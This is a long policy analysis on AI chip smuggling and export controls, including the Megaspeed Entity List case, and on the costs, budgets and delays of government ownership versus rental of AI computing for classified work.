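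In late November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion but did not state in the rule that any diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said the listing had "zero effect" because BIS left out a provision covering foreign-made chips (Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen*). That seems too strong for AI accelerators, because a separate provision already covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and since November 19 those chips have needed a license for Singapore and Malaysia regardless of the listing.

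Megaspeed denies breaking the rules and says Alice Huang left in August 2025 (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). It also says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it over six months and found no violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Even if that is true, an inspection shows only that the chips were there at the time. The Chinese embassy called the spying allegations groundless smears. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven listed companies, says its listing was a mistake and that it has never diverted restricted chips (Fakti, *Nvidia scandal widens*).

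Singapore has charged Li Ming, an associate of Alice Huang, over alleged false statements to the server maker Supermicro about who was buying its equipment and where it would go. The charges don't mention Megaspeed, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*. Nobody has yet proved in court that Megaspeed sent a chip to China.

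The case still reflects badly on enforcement. In early November, Nvidia insisted that investigators had "debunked" the diversion claims a year earlier, but a month later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he wanted to get to the bottom of them. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel that the company probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker. The government was slow too, taking about two years from the start of its investigation to the listing. More may come out soon, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on December 9, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify in private on December 17.

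### How much gets through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers either add up reported cases, which misses undetected smuggling, or compare what China appears to have with what it could have bought legally or made. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would take about 2,500 systems like the one in Shanghai. Smuggling on that scale would require warehouses, freight companies and false paperwork.

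Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10% with smuggled chips and just over 5% without them. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's shares imply, the difference is about a million, twice ChinaTalk's smuggling figure. But the two Epoch estimates cover different dates, and some of the difference could be legal chips whose owners Epoch doesn't track. The true figure for smuggling is probably in the hundreds of thousands, but it could be higher.

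ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents is even rougher, because rented chips never enter China and so leave no customs record there. The license applications that data centers must file by February could give the government its first good count, if operators are honest about their customers.

### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that export controls protect the American lead is Huawei's trouble replacing TSMC and foreign memory. That trouble comes from controls on foundries, chipmaking machines and memory, rather than on finished chips.

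Companies applied for licenses to ship 3.4 million finished chips to China in six months, more than the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use from all sources in early 2026. Some of those applications probably covered the same customers twice, but the refusals must have kept a lot of computing power out of China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy works against this by giving China high-end chips it couldn't otherwise get, which would help it build better frontier models.

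Critics reply that the controls push China to replace American chips. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written after the October 2023 changes, describes the policy as a bet that time and innovation favor the US even as China speeds up its search for substitutes. The controls seem to have helped Huawei in China, where AI companies have had to make its chips and software work.

The H200 episode suggests that selling China more American chips would not stop it from developing substitutes. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing limited the imports to protect its own chipmakers. The controls might still speed up that development somewhat, since Beijing can restrict imports only as long as Chinese companies can get by without them.

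### Revenue at home and chips for Americans

Huang told senators that the US is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Kessler similarly argued that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen American technology abroad. Lost sales also mean less money for research.

That cost is small at the moment. At the rate of its $2.4 billion quarter in China, Nvidia would sell less than $10 billion a year there, and it expects at least $1 trillion from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027. While chips are scarce, it can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers. The loss would matter more if the AI boom faded and Nvidia needed customers.

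The shortage also strengthens the case for keeping chips at home. If all the approved chips were H200s, their high-bandwidth memory would be enough for about 430,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or around 7% of the accelerators Nvidia will make in 2026. The 50% cap doesn't prevent this use of memory, because it counts only shipments of the same chip. Huang himself told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Bills in Congress would give American buyers first claim.

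None of these chips would automatically go to an intelligence agency, though. Most would go to the highest bidder, probably an American cloud company.

### Checking where chips are

If exporters can't rely on customers' paperwork, they could use the chip to help verify its location. A server in a known place would send the chip an attestation request and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds of its request, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply.

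A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, but the location check has other weaknesses. A slow reply might mean only that the network is congested. A chip that is offline doesn't respond, so someone has to visit the data center to find out why. TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and anyone who did the same to a chip being checked could reply from a computer in Singapore while the chip was in China.

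The Chip Security Act would require such built-in safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposes it, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could undermine global trust in American chips (Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026)). Its members would have to pay for the safeguards and might lose sales, but the worry about trust has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking chips.

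Nvidia is now doing some of this voluntarily. It will require certain overseas cloud providers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of its chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies China chip sales violations*. Software is easier to introduce than new hardware, but it only works if customers keep it running, which a smuggler wouldn't do. It could still reveal that chips have gone missing from a data center after an inspection.

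The objection about trust is much stronger against a feature that could switch a chip off than against one that only reports its location. But buyers can't easily tell the two apart from outside, and American agencies would have the same problem. Nvidia sells those agencies the same processors it sells abroad, so hardware built to track exported chips would probably end up in classified data centers too. Publishing the feature's design and letting buyers check that it can't do anything else would answer much of the objection from both groups.

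## Should the government own its AI computers or rent them?

The government should probably own the machines for classified work that runs every day and rent most of the rest. Owning is cheaper when the machines stay busy, and no company can take them back in a crisis. But the chips age quickly, and the Pentagon's large plan for owning them includes no visible funding to replace them. As of early December 2026, there was also no public sign that Congress had provided any money for the first round.

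Agencies can get AI computers in four main ways:

| | Who pays for the machines | Who operates them | Who controls them | When new chips arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (the Pentagon's AI Arsenal) | Congress, up front | Government staff and contractors | The government | When Congress provides more money |
| Rental (Amazon, CoreWeave) | The cloud company, which recovers the cost in fees | The company, with cleared staff | The company, within the contract | When the company expects enough customers |
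| Land for computing (Fort Bliss, Dugway) | A private developer | The developer | The developer | When commercial customers want them |
| Laboratory partnership (Los Alamos) | The Energy Department, and in some newer deals the chip company | The laboratory | The laboratory, though the AI company sets terms for its model | Usually with the next machine, after five years or so |

### The Pentagon's request for its own machines

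In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money into three lines:

- $29.5 billion for purchases by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, under the name AI Arsenal
- $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks
- $4.2 billion for equipment that DISA would buy

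The AI Arsenal line in the Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) pays both to build hardened data centers at several sites, all accredited for the most sensitive intelligence, and to fill them with an initial fleet of accelerators and supercomputers. The DISA lines pay for supporting equipment, overdue maintenance and upgrades to secure facilities, according to Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget*.

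The Pentagon wants to stop buying scattered clusters one office at a time, a practice it calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Pooling machines makes sense because an idle cluster in one office can't help an analyst in another. A Pentagon official also said the machines would support AI across the whole federal government, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It isn't clear how this would fit with the spy agencies' separate $9 billion request.

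Despite the name, the request includes some capacity that contractors, not the government, would own and operate. It also includes regional computing centers abroad, next to military commands, and small units in shipping containers for use near the fighting.

If half of the plan's $29.5 billion went to Blackwell racks at $3.5 million each, the Pentagon could buy about 4,200 racks with roughly 300,000 accelerators. At 120 kilowatts per rack, they would draw about 500 megawatts before cooling, which is as much as 400,000 homes use. The Pentagon would need that power at secure sites, most of which don't exist yet.

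The weak point is paying to replace the chips. The budget book forecasts $190 million for 2028, $135 million for 2029, $438 million for 2030 and $420 million for 2031, but those figures cover the whole account that contains AI Arsenal and several unrelated programs. Even if all of that money went to accelerators, it would replace only a small part of the fleet. The Pentagon may plan to ask for more one-time money later, which wouldn't appear in the forecast. If it doesn't get any, its data centers will still have mostly 2027 chips in 2031.

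### What Congress has done with it

The Pentagon requested all of the $46 billion through its $350 billion reconciliation request rather than its ordinary budget. Federal Budget IQ noted in mid-2026 that no reconciliation bill existed yet, and warned that requesting the money this way made it much less likely to arrive. By July, the top Republican appropriators had also lost enthusiasm for the idea, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026).

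The White House sent Congress a separate $87.6 billion emergency request in June, mainly because of the Iran war. It included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs, but no dedicated money for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and discloses this in the article.

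The House Appropriations Committee approved its $1.1 trillion defense bill on a 34–27 party-line vote, MeriTalk reported. In its report, the committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its regular bill, but the items MeriTalk lists are missile defense, drones and munitions, not AI infrastructure. Both committees objected to relying on reconciliation, but neither seems to have moved the AI money into its regular bill.

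The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives two reasons for preferring annual funding over reconciliation. A stopgap bill keeps programs in the annual budget going but does not extend those funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon had also committed only half of its money from the last reconciliation package almost a year after it passed.

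The committee was thinking mostly of missiles, which last for decades, but its argument is stronger for accelerators, which need replacing every few years. The Pentagon counters that reconciliation suits large, one-time investments, which is reasonable for buildings, power lines and cooling. Funding the sites with one-time money and the chips with annual money would fit both arguments better than the current request does.

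Republicans have little time left to pass the package alone, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The new Congress could still put a smaller version in an annual bill, where it would have to compete with ships and munitions for funding.

### Renting from Amazon or CoreWeave

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI data centers for the government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026, according to Maruccia's *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud for the US government*. Agencies would rent Amazon's Trainium chips or Nvidia's accelerators.

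Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin accelerators per 100 megawatts implies that 1.3 gigawatts could run about 520,000. Classified users would get fewer, because some of the capacity will go to GovCloud, which is for unclassified work, and to ordinary servers. Amazon committed to spending "up to" $50 billion, so it can build less if agencies don't sign up.

Renting appeals to the government because Amazon pays for the buildings and takes the risk that the chips go out of date. A cloud company can also spread its costs over many agencies. Amazon says its government regions serve more than 11,000 agencies.

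But renting hasn't reliably delivered new chips to classified networks. Amazon ran most of the intelligence agencies' classified cloud in May 2026, and those agencies still had too few Grace Blackwell chips to use the newest ChatGPT. A cloud company upgrades its commercial data centers quickly because thousands of customers want the latest chips. A top-secret region has only a few customers, and a company that installs the wrong chip there can't rent it to anyone else, so it will probably wait for a firm order.

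Renting also leaves the choice of models partly to others. Amazon announced that it would offer agencies models including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. A few months later the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products from its offices, so Pentagon users lost Claude, one of the service's main attractions.

On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents accelerators to the biggest AI developers, announced that it would install its platform inside accredited secure facilities in partnership with the defense contractor Leidos. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave would provide the AI cloud, while Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design, cyber operations and the connection to agencies' missions.

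This could be faster than waiting for a large cloud company to build a new region, because CoreWeave's whole business is installing new accelerators and Leidos already has the clearances. It also gives CoreWeave customers beyond the few giant companies it depends on. But if one of those companies cut its spending, CoreWeave could run into financial trouble while hosting part of an agency's classified computing.

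The government usually pays rent from operation and maintenance money, which also covers training, fuel and repairs. Lackey describes how the Iran war drained those accounts in 2026, leading the Navy to cut exercises and flight hours. He is writing about software, but the same budget pays for most cloud services. In a war, when commanders need computing most, the government must pay for both rented computing and flight hours from the same money. Owned machines need operating money too, but much less of it, because the government has already paid for the chips.

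### Land in exchange for computing

The military has fenced land with armed guards but little money for data centers, and the private developers who could fund them struggle to find sites. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to lease land to private developers. In March 2026 the Army chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne, a data center company, for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

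Carlyle's 1,384-acre site has a target date of 2027, and CyrusOne's 1,201-acre site is due in 2029, according to XYZ's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*, a Polish report. The Air Force has offered land at five more bases. The best public description of the terms comes from the Conservative Free Press, a partisan news site. According to that site, the developers would finance, build, own and run the data centers under 50-year leases, and eventually tear them down. The military would get a share of the computing power instead of cash rent, and the developers could sell the rest commercially.

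Whether this is a good deal depends on the size of the Army's share, which it hasn't published. The law generally requires the military to get at least fair market value for land it leases. If the Fort Bliss land is worth $10,000 an acre per year, which would be a lot for desert, the Army would be owed about $14 million a year. At $3.50 an hour each, that would rent about 450 accelerators all year, or six racks. A one-gigawatt site could hold around 400,000. The Army could ask for much more than the land alone is worth, because it also offers security and a faster route to a permit, but it has to negotiate for it.

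The lease also has to set out how the share keeps up with technology. If the Army took a fixed number of 2027 accelerators, the share would be nearly worthless by 2037, with 40 years of the lease left. A fixed percentage of the site's total computing power would stay current, because the developer would have to buy new chips for its commercial tenants anyway. This may be the only one of the four arrangements in which the government gets new chips without asking for them.

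Putting a commercial data center on a base wouldn't be enough to let the Army use it for secret work. The Army's share of the computers would need to be in a separate accredited space, with its own network and cleared staff. Otherwise, the Army could use them only for unclassified work, for which the military can already rent capacity elsewhere.

In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Pine Bluff Arsenal and Tooele Army Depot. It said it wouldn't consider proposals for a data center alone and preferred projects that come with their own power plant, according to Wilkins's *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* (2026). Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were already in the Army's plans by the summer.

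Requiring developers to build power plants partly addresses the neighbors' main complaint. Local reporters found that the Fort Bliss data center could use more electricity than the whole city of El Paso. The Army says developers will bring their own power and water, but some members of Congress doubt it. An on-site gas plant would also pollute the neighbors' air. Bases have historically been exempt from many pollution rules, and some have polluted badly. Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, for example, leaked fuel and solvents into groundwater.

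Lawmakers have mostly asked for studies rather than bans:

- Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon assess energy and water use, security, noise, light pollution and supply chains before it signs any deal.
- Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense spending panel, said residents could expect Congress to check the strain on local power and water first. His committee's bill requires some scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, according to Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.
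- Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat, wanted to forbid AI data centers on federal land. Republican appropriators rejected the amendment, and she introduced it as a separate bill.

The administration and some Republicans answer that the Pentagon already considers these effects and that more procedure would slow the US in its competition with China. That argument seems weak for a 50-year lease, because six months of study would be 1% of its length and a base commander who later discovers a water shortage can't easily move the data center. The House's proposed ban on certain foreign parts would probably delay construction more than the studies would.

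### Supercomputers at the Energy Department

The Energy Department has owned very large computers for decades because its laboratories need them to simulate nuclear weapons. One of those laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico, is an example of how a government-owned machine can run a private company's model.

Los Alamos unveiled its Venado supercomputer in April 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper units, each pairing a general-purpose processor with an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos then installed OpenAI's o3 and moved the machine to a classified network.

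The government owns the computer, Los Alamos runs it, and OpenAI supplied the parameters of its o3 model under an agreement. Scientists' questions never leave the building. The laboratory could probably also keep o3 running for as long as the hardware works, even if OpenAI lost interest, although the agreement might not allow it. If an agency rents access to a model instead, the company can withdraw it.

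But Los Alamos can run the next model only if OpenAI agrees to supply it and the lab's Venado supercomputer can handle it. If each Venado accelerator has the standard 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the machine has about 246 terabytes in total, far more than a 10-trillion-parameter model needs. But Venado lacks the fast connections that link the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack, so a model designed for that rack would run slowly on Venado or need new software.

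Owning the computers doesn't guarantee an agency access to the best closed models. The NSA needed its own deal with OpenAI in May 2026 as well as new chips, and an agency with 100,000 AI Arsenal accelerators would need similar deals. It could run open models without permission, because anyone can download their parameters. To run the best closed models, it would need each company to hand over its model's parameters, the company's most valuable file. Some companies might hesitate, because each additional site with a copy would give spies another place to steal it.

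The newer Energy Department machines are much larger. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and a smaller one, Equinox, with 10,000. Los Alamos chose Nvidia's Vera Rubin for two successor machines. One of them, Mission, is for classified weapons work, and the lab expected to start using it in 2027.

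Companies are also starting to help pay for computers at government laboratories. Under a $1 billion partnership for two machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, AMD and its partners supply the computers and much of the capital, the department hosts them, and both sides share the computing time. The arrangement is similar to the Army's land deal, except that a government laboratory runs the machines. Scientists get new chips sooner than they would through an ordinary purchase, but a laboratory could end up choosing the chip whose maker offers the best financing rather than the one that suits its work.

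Energy Department laboratories usually keep a machine for five or six years. Oak Ridge, for example, ran its Summit supercomputer from 2018 to 2024. The labs get good value from aging chips because scientists queue for time and the machines are rarely idle. Intelligence agencies could partly do the same by running urgent questions first and processing the backlog of intercepts overnight.

### What 10,000 accelerators would cost

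How much an agency uses its machines matters more than almost anything else in the choice between owning and renting. Suppose it needs 10,000 Blackwell accelerators for four years. If it owns them, the costs might be:

- $490 million for 139 racks at $3.5 million each
- $100 million for networking and storage
- $60 million for the building, which is four years' share of a $300 million secure site that lasts 20 years
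- $56 million for electricity, at 20 megawatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour
- $120 million for staff, guards and repairs

This comes to $826 million, whether the machines are busy or not. Idle chips use less electricity, but that barely changes the total.

Cloud companies don't publish prices for accelerators on top-secret networks, so the rents here are assumptions in the range of commercial prices. A four-year reservation at $3.50 an hour costs $1.23 billion, because the agency pays for every hour whether or not it uses the accelerators. Renting by the hour might cost $5 an hour, but the agency would pay only for the hours it uses.

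| | 30% use | 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| Own | $826 million | $826 million |
| Reserve for four years | $1,226 million | $1,226 million |
| Rent by the hour | $526 million | $1,402 million |

Renting AI computers by the hour costs the same as owning them if they are in use about 47% of the time. At 30% use, renting is much cheaper, and at 80% it costs 70% more than owning.

Newer chips strengthen the case for renting. Rubin does about 3.6 times as many calculations per second as Blackwell. Suppose that after two years a new accelerator does three times the work of the old one and rents for one and a half times the price, which halves the cost of the same work. An agency that rents by the hour could switch to the new accelerator, and would pay $394 million over the four years at 30% use or $1.05 billion at 80%. Owning is still cheaper at 80% use, but the agency now has to use the machines about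 63% of the time for owning to break even.

The agency that owns its machines might not be able to keep them for the full four years. If the newest models don't run on the old chips, as happened with ChatGPT and the chips the agencies had in May, the agency has to buy new ones after two years. It needs only a third as many, at one and a half times the price, so the replacement costs half of the original $590 million hardware cost. This brings the total cost of owning to $1.12 billion. Renting is then slightly cheaper even at 80% use, and the break-even point rises to about 85%.

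| | 30% use | 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| Own, keep the chips for four years | $826 million | $826 million |
| Own, replace the chips after two years | $1,121 million | $1,121 million |
| Rent by the hour, switch to new chips after two years | $394 million | $1,051 million |

Owning looks better than these tables suggest for two reasons. First, H100 rents fell after 2023 but rose again from late 2025 into early 2026, and an agency that already owned its chips would have avoided the increase. Second, an agency probably can't rent 10,000 accelerators by the hour on a classified network, because no company will keep that many idle in an accredited building in case an agency wants them. The company would ask for a reservation, which costs more than owning at any level of use unless the chips have to be replaced early and the contract lets the agency switch for free.

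Owning, however, would require the government to spend nearly $900 million on the hardware and the building before it could use the computers. A project that finishes two years late also starts with chips that are already old. An agency can lower that risk by building the site first and ordering the chips as late as possible.

### Borrowing commercial machines in a crisis

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the government shouldn't buy AI computers for the worst case. She argued this in an April 2026 op-ed for The Hill, which QOSHE reprinted as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026).

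Carroll worries that in a war the military would need to retrain its AI models quickly as conditions changed, which can take thousands of accelerators. The military could fill its classified data centers with enough chips for that surge, and DISA is already adding some to its Stratus cloud. But many would sit idle between crises, as in the 30% column of the tables or probably worse. The purchases would also raise prices for everyone else, and there still might not be enough chips for a war with China.

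She wants the military to have a plan for temporarily running classified work in commercial data centers during emergencies, under conditions defined in advance. Software, rather than separate buildings and networks, would control who could see the data and make sure none of it stayed behind. Google's cloud already protects some sensitive but unclassified government data this way. She also wants contracts modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies in return for government business in peacetime.

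The scale of commercial computing is her best argument. Companies spent an estimated $320 billion on AI hardware in 2025. Nvidia alone will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, so an emergency cluster of 10,000 would be less than 0.2% of that year's output.

The obvious objection to using commercial data centers is secrecy, and Carroll concedes that software controls aren't foolproof. Foreign nationals may work in these data centers, and physical security is looser. TEE.fail showed that someone who can open a server may be able to get around the protections built into its chips. An enemy that knew about the plan could also place someone in the likely data centers years before a war. Carroll expects the gap between software and physical separation to narrow as the technology improves. She may be right, but the military would have to rely on software separation when a leak would do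 the most harm.

The harm from exposing a model depends on the data it was trained on. A model that plans truck routes would reveal less than one trained on signals from a Chinese radar. The military could decide in peacetime which models it would be willing to move, and it probably has many like the truck-route planner.

Renting also gives the government less control. Whoever runs a rented accelerator might be able to read what it processes or switch it off, whereas an airline that lends a plane to the military doesn't learn what the troops on board are planning. Companies might refuse some uses, as Anthropic did, and the paying customers already using their accelerators would expect compensation. A contract can settle the price and permitted uses in advance, but it offers little protection if a company breaks it during a war, when the government has no time to sue. Military work might also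 make a commercial data center a target.

Carroll says commercial capacity could cut retraining from weeks to days, but she gives no measurements. Updating an existing model usually takes much less computing than training a new one, so a modest cluster that the military already owns might be enough for many updates. The military can't know how much more computing it would need without a trial, which it could run cheaply with unclassified data.

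A stricter version of her plan might avoid the worst of the secrecy problem. The military could take whole racks permanently instead of sharing machines with commercial customers for a few weeks. It would disconnect the racks from the internet and put cleared staff in the room. Because the racks would never be returned, nobody would have to prove that the software had erased every trace of secret data. At $3.5 million per rack, keeping 139 of them would cost about $490 million, but the government would pay only if the crisis came. The rooms would need locks, power and separate cables beforehand, and the contract would have to name the racks.

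## Why do new chips take so long to reach classified networks?

Amazon began renting Nvidia's H100 to commercial customers in July 2023. It added the chip to its Secret cloud, which runs secret-level government work, about 13 months later, on August 15, 2024 (AWS, 2024). Blackwell racks are harder to install because they need liquid cooling. In May 2026, ten months after Amazon began renting Grace Blackwell chips to commercial customers, intelligence agencies still had too few of them to use the newest ChatGPT. Most of the delay comes from budgets, buildings and security approvals, although the chip shortage makes it worse.

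### From the H100 to Rubin

| Date | Commercial customers | Government customers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia unveils the H100 | |
| July 2023 | Amazon rents out the H100 | |
| March 2024 | Nvidia unveils Blackwell | |
| August 2024 | | The H100 reaches Amazon's Secret cloud |
| May 2025 | Amazon rents out the B200, an air-cooled Blackwell | |
| July 2025 | Amazon rents out liquid-cooled Grace Blackwell systems | |
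| November–December 2025 | Amazon rents out the upgraded B300 and GB300 | |
| April 2026 | | The B300 reaches Amazon's unclassified government cloud |
| May 2026 | | The B200 reaches that cloud; classified networks are short of Grace Blackwell |
| Fall 2026 | Nvidia ships Rubin | |

Amazon's commercial customers got Blackwell nine months after the H100 reached the Secret cloud. During those nine months, classified users were roughly level with commercial customers, though without the H200. With a new chip every year, a 13-month delay would always leave classified users at least one generation behind.

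Unclassified government work also waits for new chips. The B200 reached Amazon's unclassified government cloud on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026), 51 weeks after AWS announced its general availability in *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025). The newer B300 took only about five months, according to a copy of Amazon's notice, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (devamazonaws, 2026). So the delay isn't fixed, and Amazon can move faster when it has the space and expects customers.

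There is no public date for the arrival of Blackwell chips in Amazon's Secret or Top Secret clouds. Some may have arrived without an announcement, since users of the military's Maven system had newer versions of ChatGPT by September.

Military commands can also install their own chips, but on a small scale. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, put four H100s on its classified network and arranged to buy 24 more through a research agreement with an Air Force laboratory and the cloud company Lambda, ExecutiveGov reported. Its data chief said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Pentagon had that much computing power for classified networks. The 28 chips would fill three and a half standard servers. The Naval Postgraduate School in California has installed a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips for students and researchers, according to its *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, so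 the Pentagon can evidently get a new rack when it has a place to install it.

An agency that starts without money or a suitable room faces a much longer wait. Suppose that in June 2026 it decided to buy its own liquid-cooled racks, and each step had to wait for the previous one. These durations are assumptions:

| Step | Time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Get the money from Congress | 19 months | January 2028 |
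| Choose a supplier | 6 months | July 2028 |
| Refit a secure building | 18 months | January 2030 |
| Install, test and authorize the system | 6 months | July 2030 |

That is just over four years, enough time for Nvidia to release about four more generations. Some steps can overlap, which might save a year. The agency can also avoid ending up with 2026 chips if its contract lets it choose the chips near the end.

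### Budgets and stopgaps

Pentagon offices plan their budgets more than a year before the federal fiscal year starts on October 1. The White House normally sends the request to Congress in February, and Congress is supposed to pass it by October. An office planning its 2028 purchases in mid-2026 has to guess which chips will be on sale and how much computing power it will need.

That guess is hard to make, especially in a war. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* that Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. Use of the network quadrupled, and AI agents processed 894 million tokens a day. That is about 10,000 tokens a second, which one Blackwell rack could probably handle, depending on the model. A few racks in the right place might have covered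 this surge, even if the military needs far more for other work.

Congress rarely passes annual spending bills on time, and under a stopgap bill the Pentagon generally can't start new programs or speed up production. An office that planned to buy its first liquid-cooled racks in October 2026 would probably still have been waiting in early December, unless it had money left from an earlier year.

The money also comes in categories, each with its own purpose and deadline:

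| Category | What it might pay for | Time to commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | Cloud rent, repairs | 1 year |
| Research | Testing and adapting a model | 2 years |
| Procurement | Racks | 3 years |
| Military construction | A new secure building | 5 years |

One AI system can need money from all four funding categories. If the racks get funded and the building doesn't, the agency can't simply move money between them. Mahmood (2026) reports that these categories routinely delay AI and software purchases by months and sometimes stop them entirely. Mahmood wrote the paper, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump.

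The rules exist because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Without them, the Pentagon could spend a ship repair budget on accelerators without telling Congress first. Annual deadlines also give lawmakers a regular chance to stop a project that isn't working.

### Why appropriators dislike one-time money for chips

Reconciliation avoids some of these problems. Congress passes a budget resolution that sets how much committees may change spending, and the committees then write the bill. Republicans used it to approve about $150 billion in extra defense money during the fiscal 2026 cycle, according to MeriTalk. Congress can make such money available for several years, which helps when a building takes two years to finish.

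Appropriators in both chambers objected to using reconciliation to pay for recurring needs. House appropriators added that reconciliation has its own timetable, committees and approval rules. Both appropriations committees have an interest in objecting, since reconciliation reduces their control, but chips that age quickly are a good test of their argument.

Suppose the Pentagon has $3.5 billion for racks that cost $3.5 million each. It can buy 1,000 at once or 250 a year for four years. If the computing power it gets per dollar doubles every two years, the fleets compare like this, measured in first-year racks:

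| | Buy everything in year 1 | Buy a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Year 3 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Year 4 | 1,000 | 1,810 |
| Total over four years | 4,000 | 3,760 |

Over four years, the two plans provide about the same amount of computing. Buying at once is much better during a shortage, but it leaves the Pentagon with an old fleet and no money to replace it. Buying yearly ensures that some machines can always run the newest models. The Pentagon could reasonably combine the two, with a large first purchase and a smaller amount in each annual budget afterward.

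### Cloud contracts and other agreements

The Pentagon buys most of its large-scale cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a ten-year contract from 2022 worth up to $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders under it. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* reported that they had received more than $3.9 billion in orders. According to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders*, the Navy placed one central order with each company in June 2026 so that its offices could buy through those orders instead of arranging their own. Intelligence agencies have a separate cloud contract.

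Replacing JWCC is taking about three years. DISA was in the early phases of planning a successor in August 2024, according to Albon's *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor* (2024). DISA intended to launch the new contract in early 2026, but then widened the plan to include smaller companies. Bidding for the main part, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, opened on September 8, 2026, and offers were due on October 6 (MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*). DISA projects an award between July and September 2027.

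This delay probably doesn't hold up chips much, because the Pentagon can keep ordering from the four current companies. It matters more to companies outside the contract, such as CoreWeave. DISA plans to take bids on a second contract for them in early 2027.

Competition takes time partly because losing bidders can challenge the result. In 2019, the Pentagon awarded its previous large cloud contract to Microsoft alone. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021. But competition keeps prices down, makes favoritism harder and reduces the risk of depending on one company.

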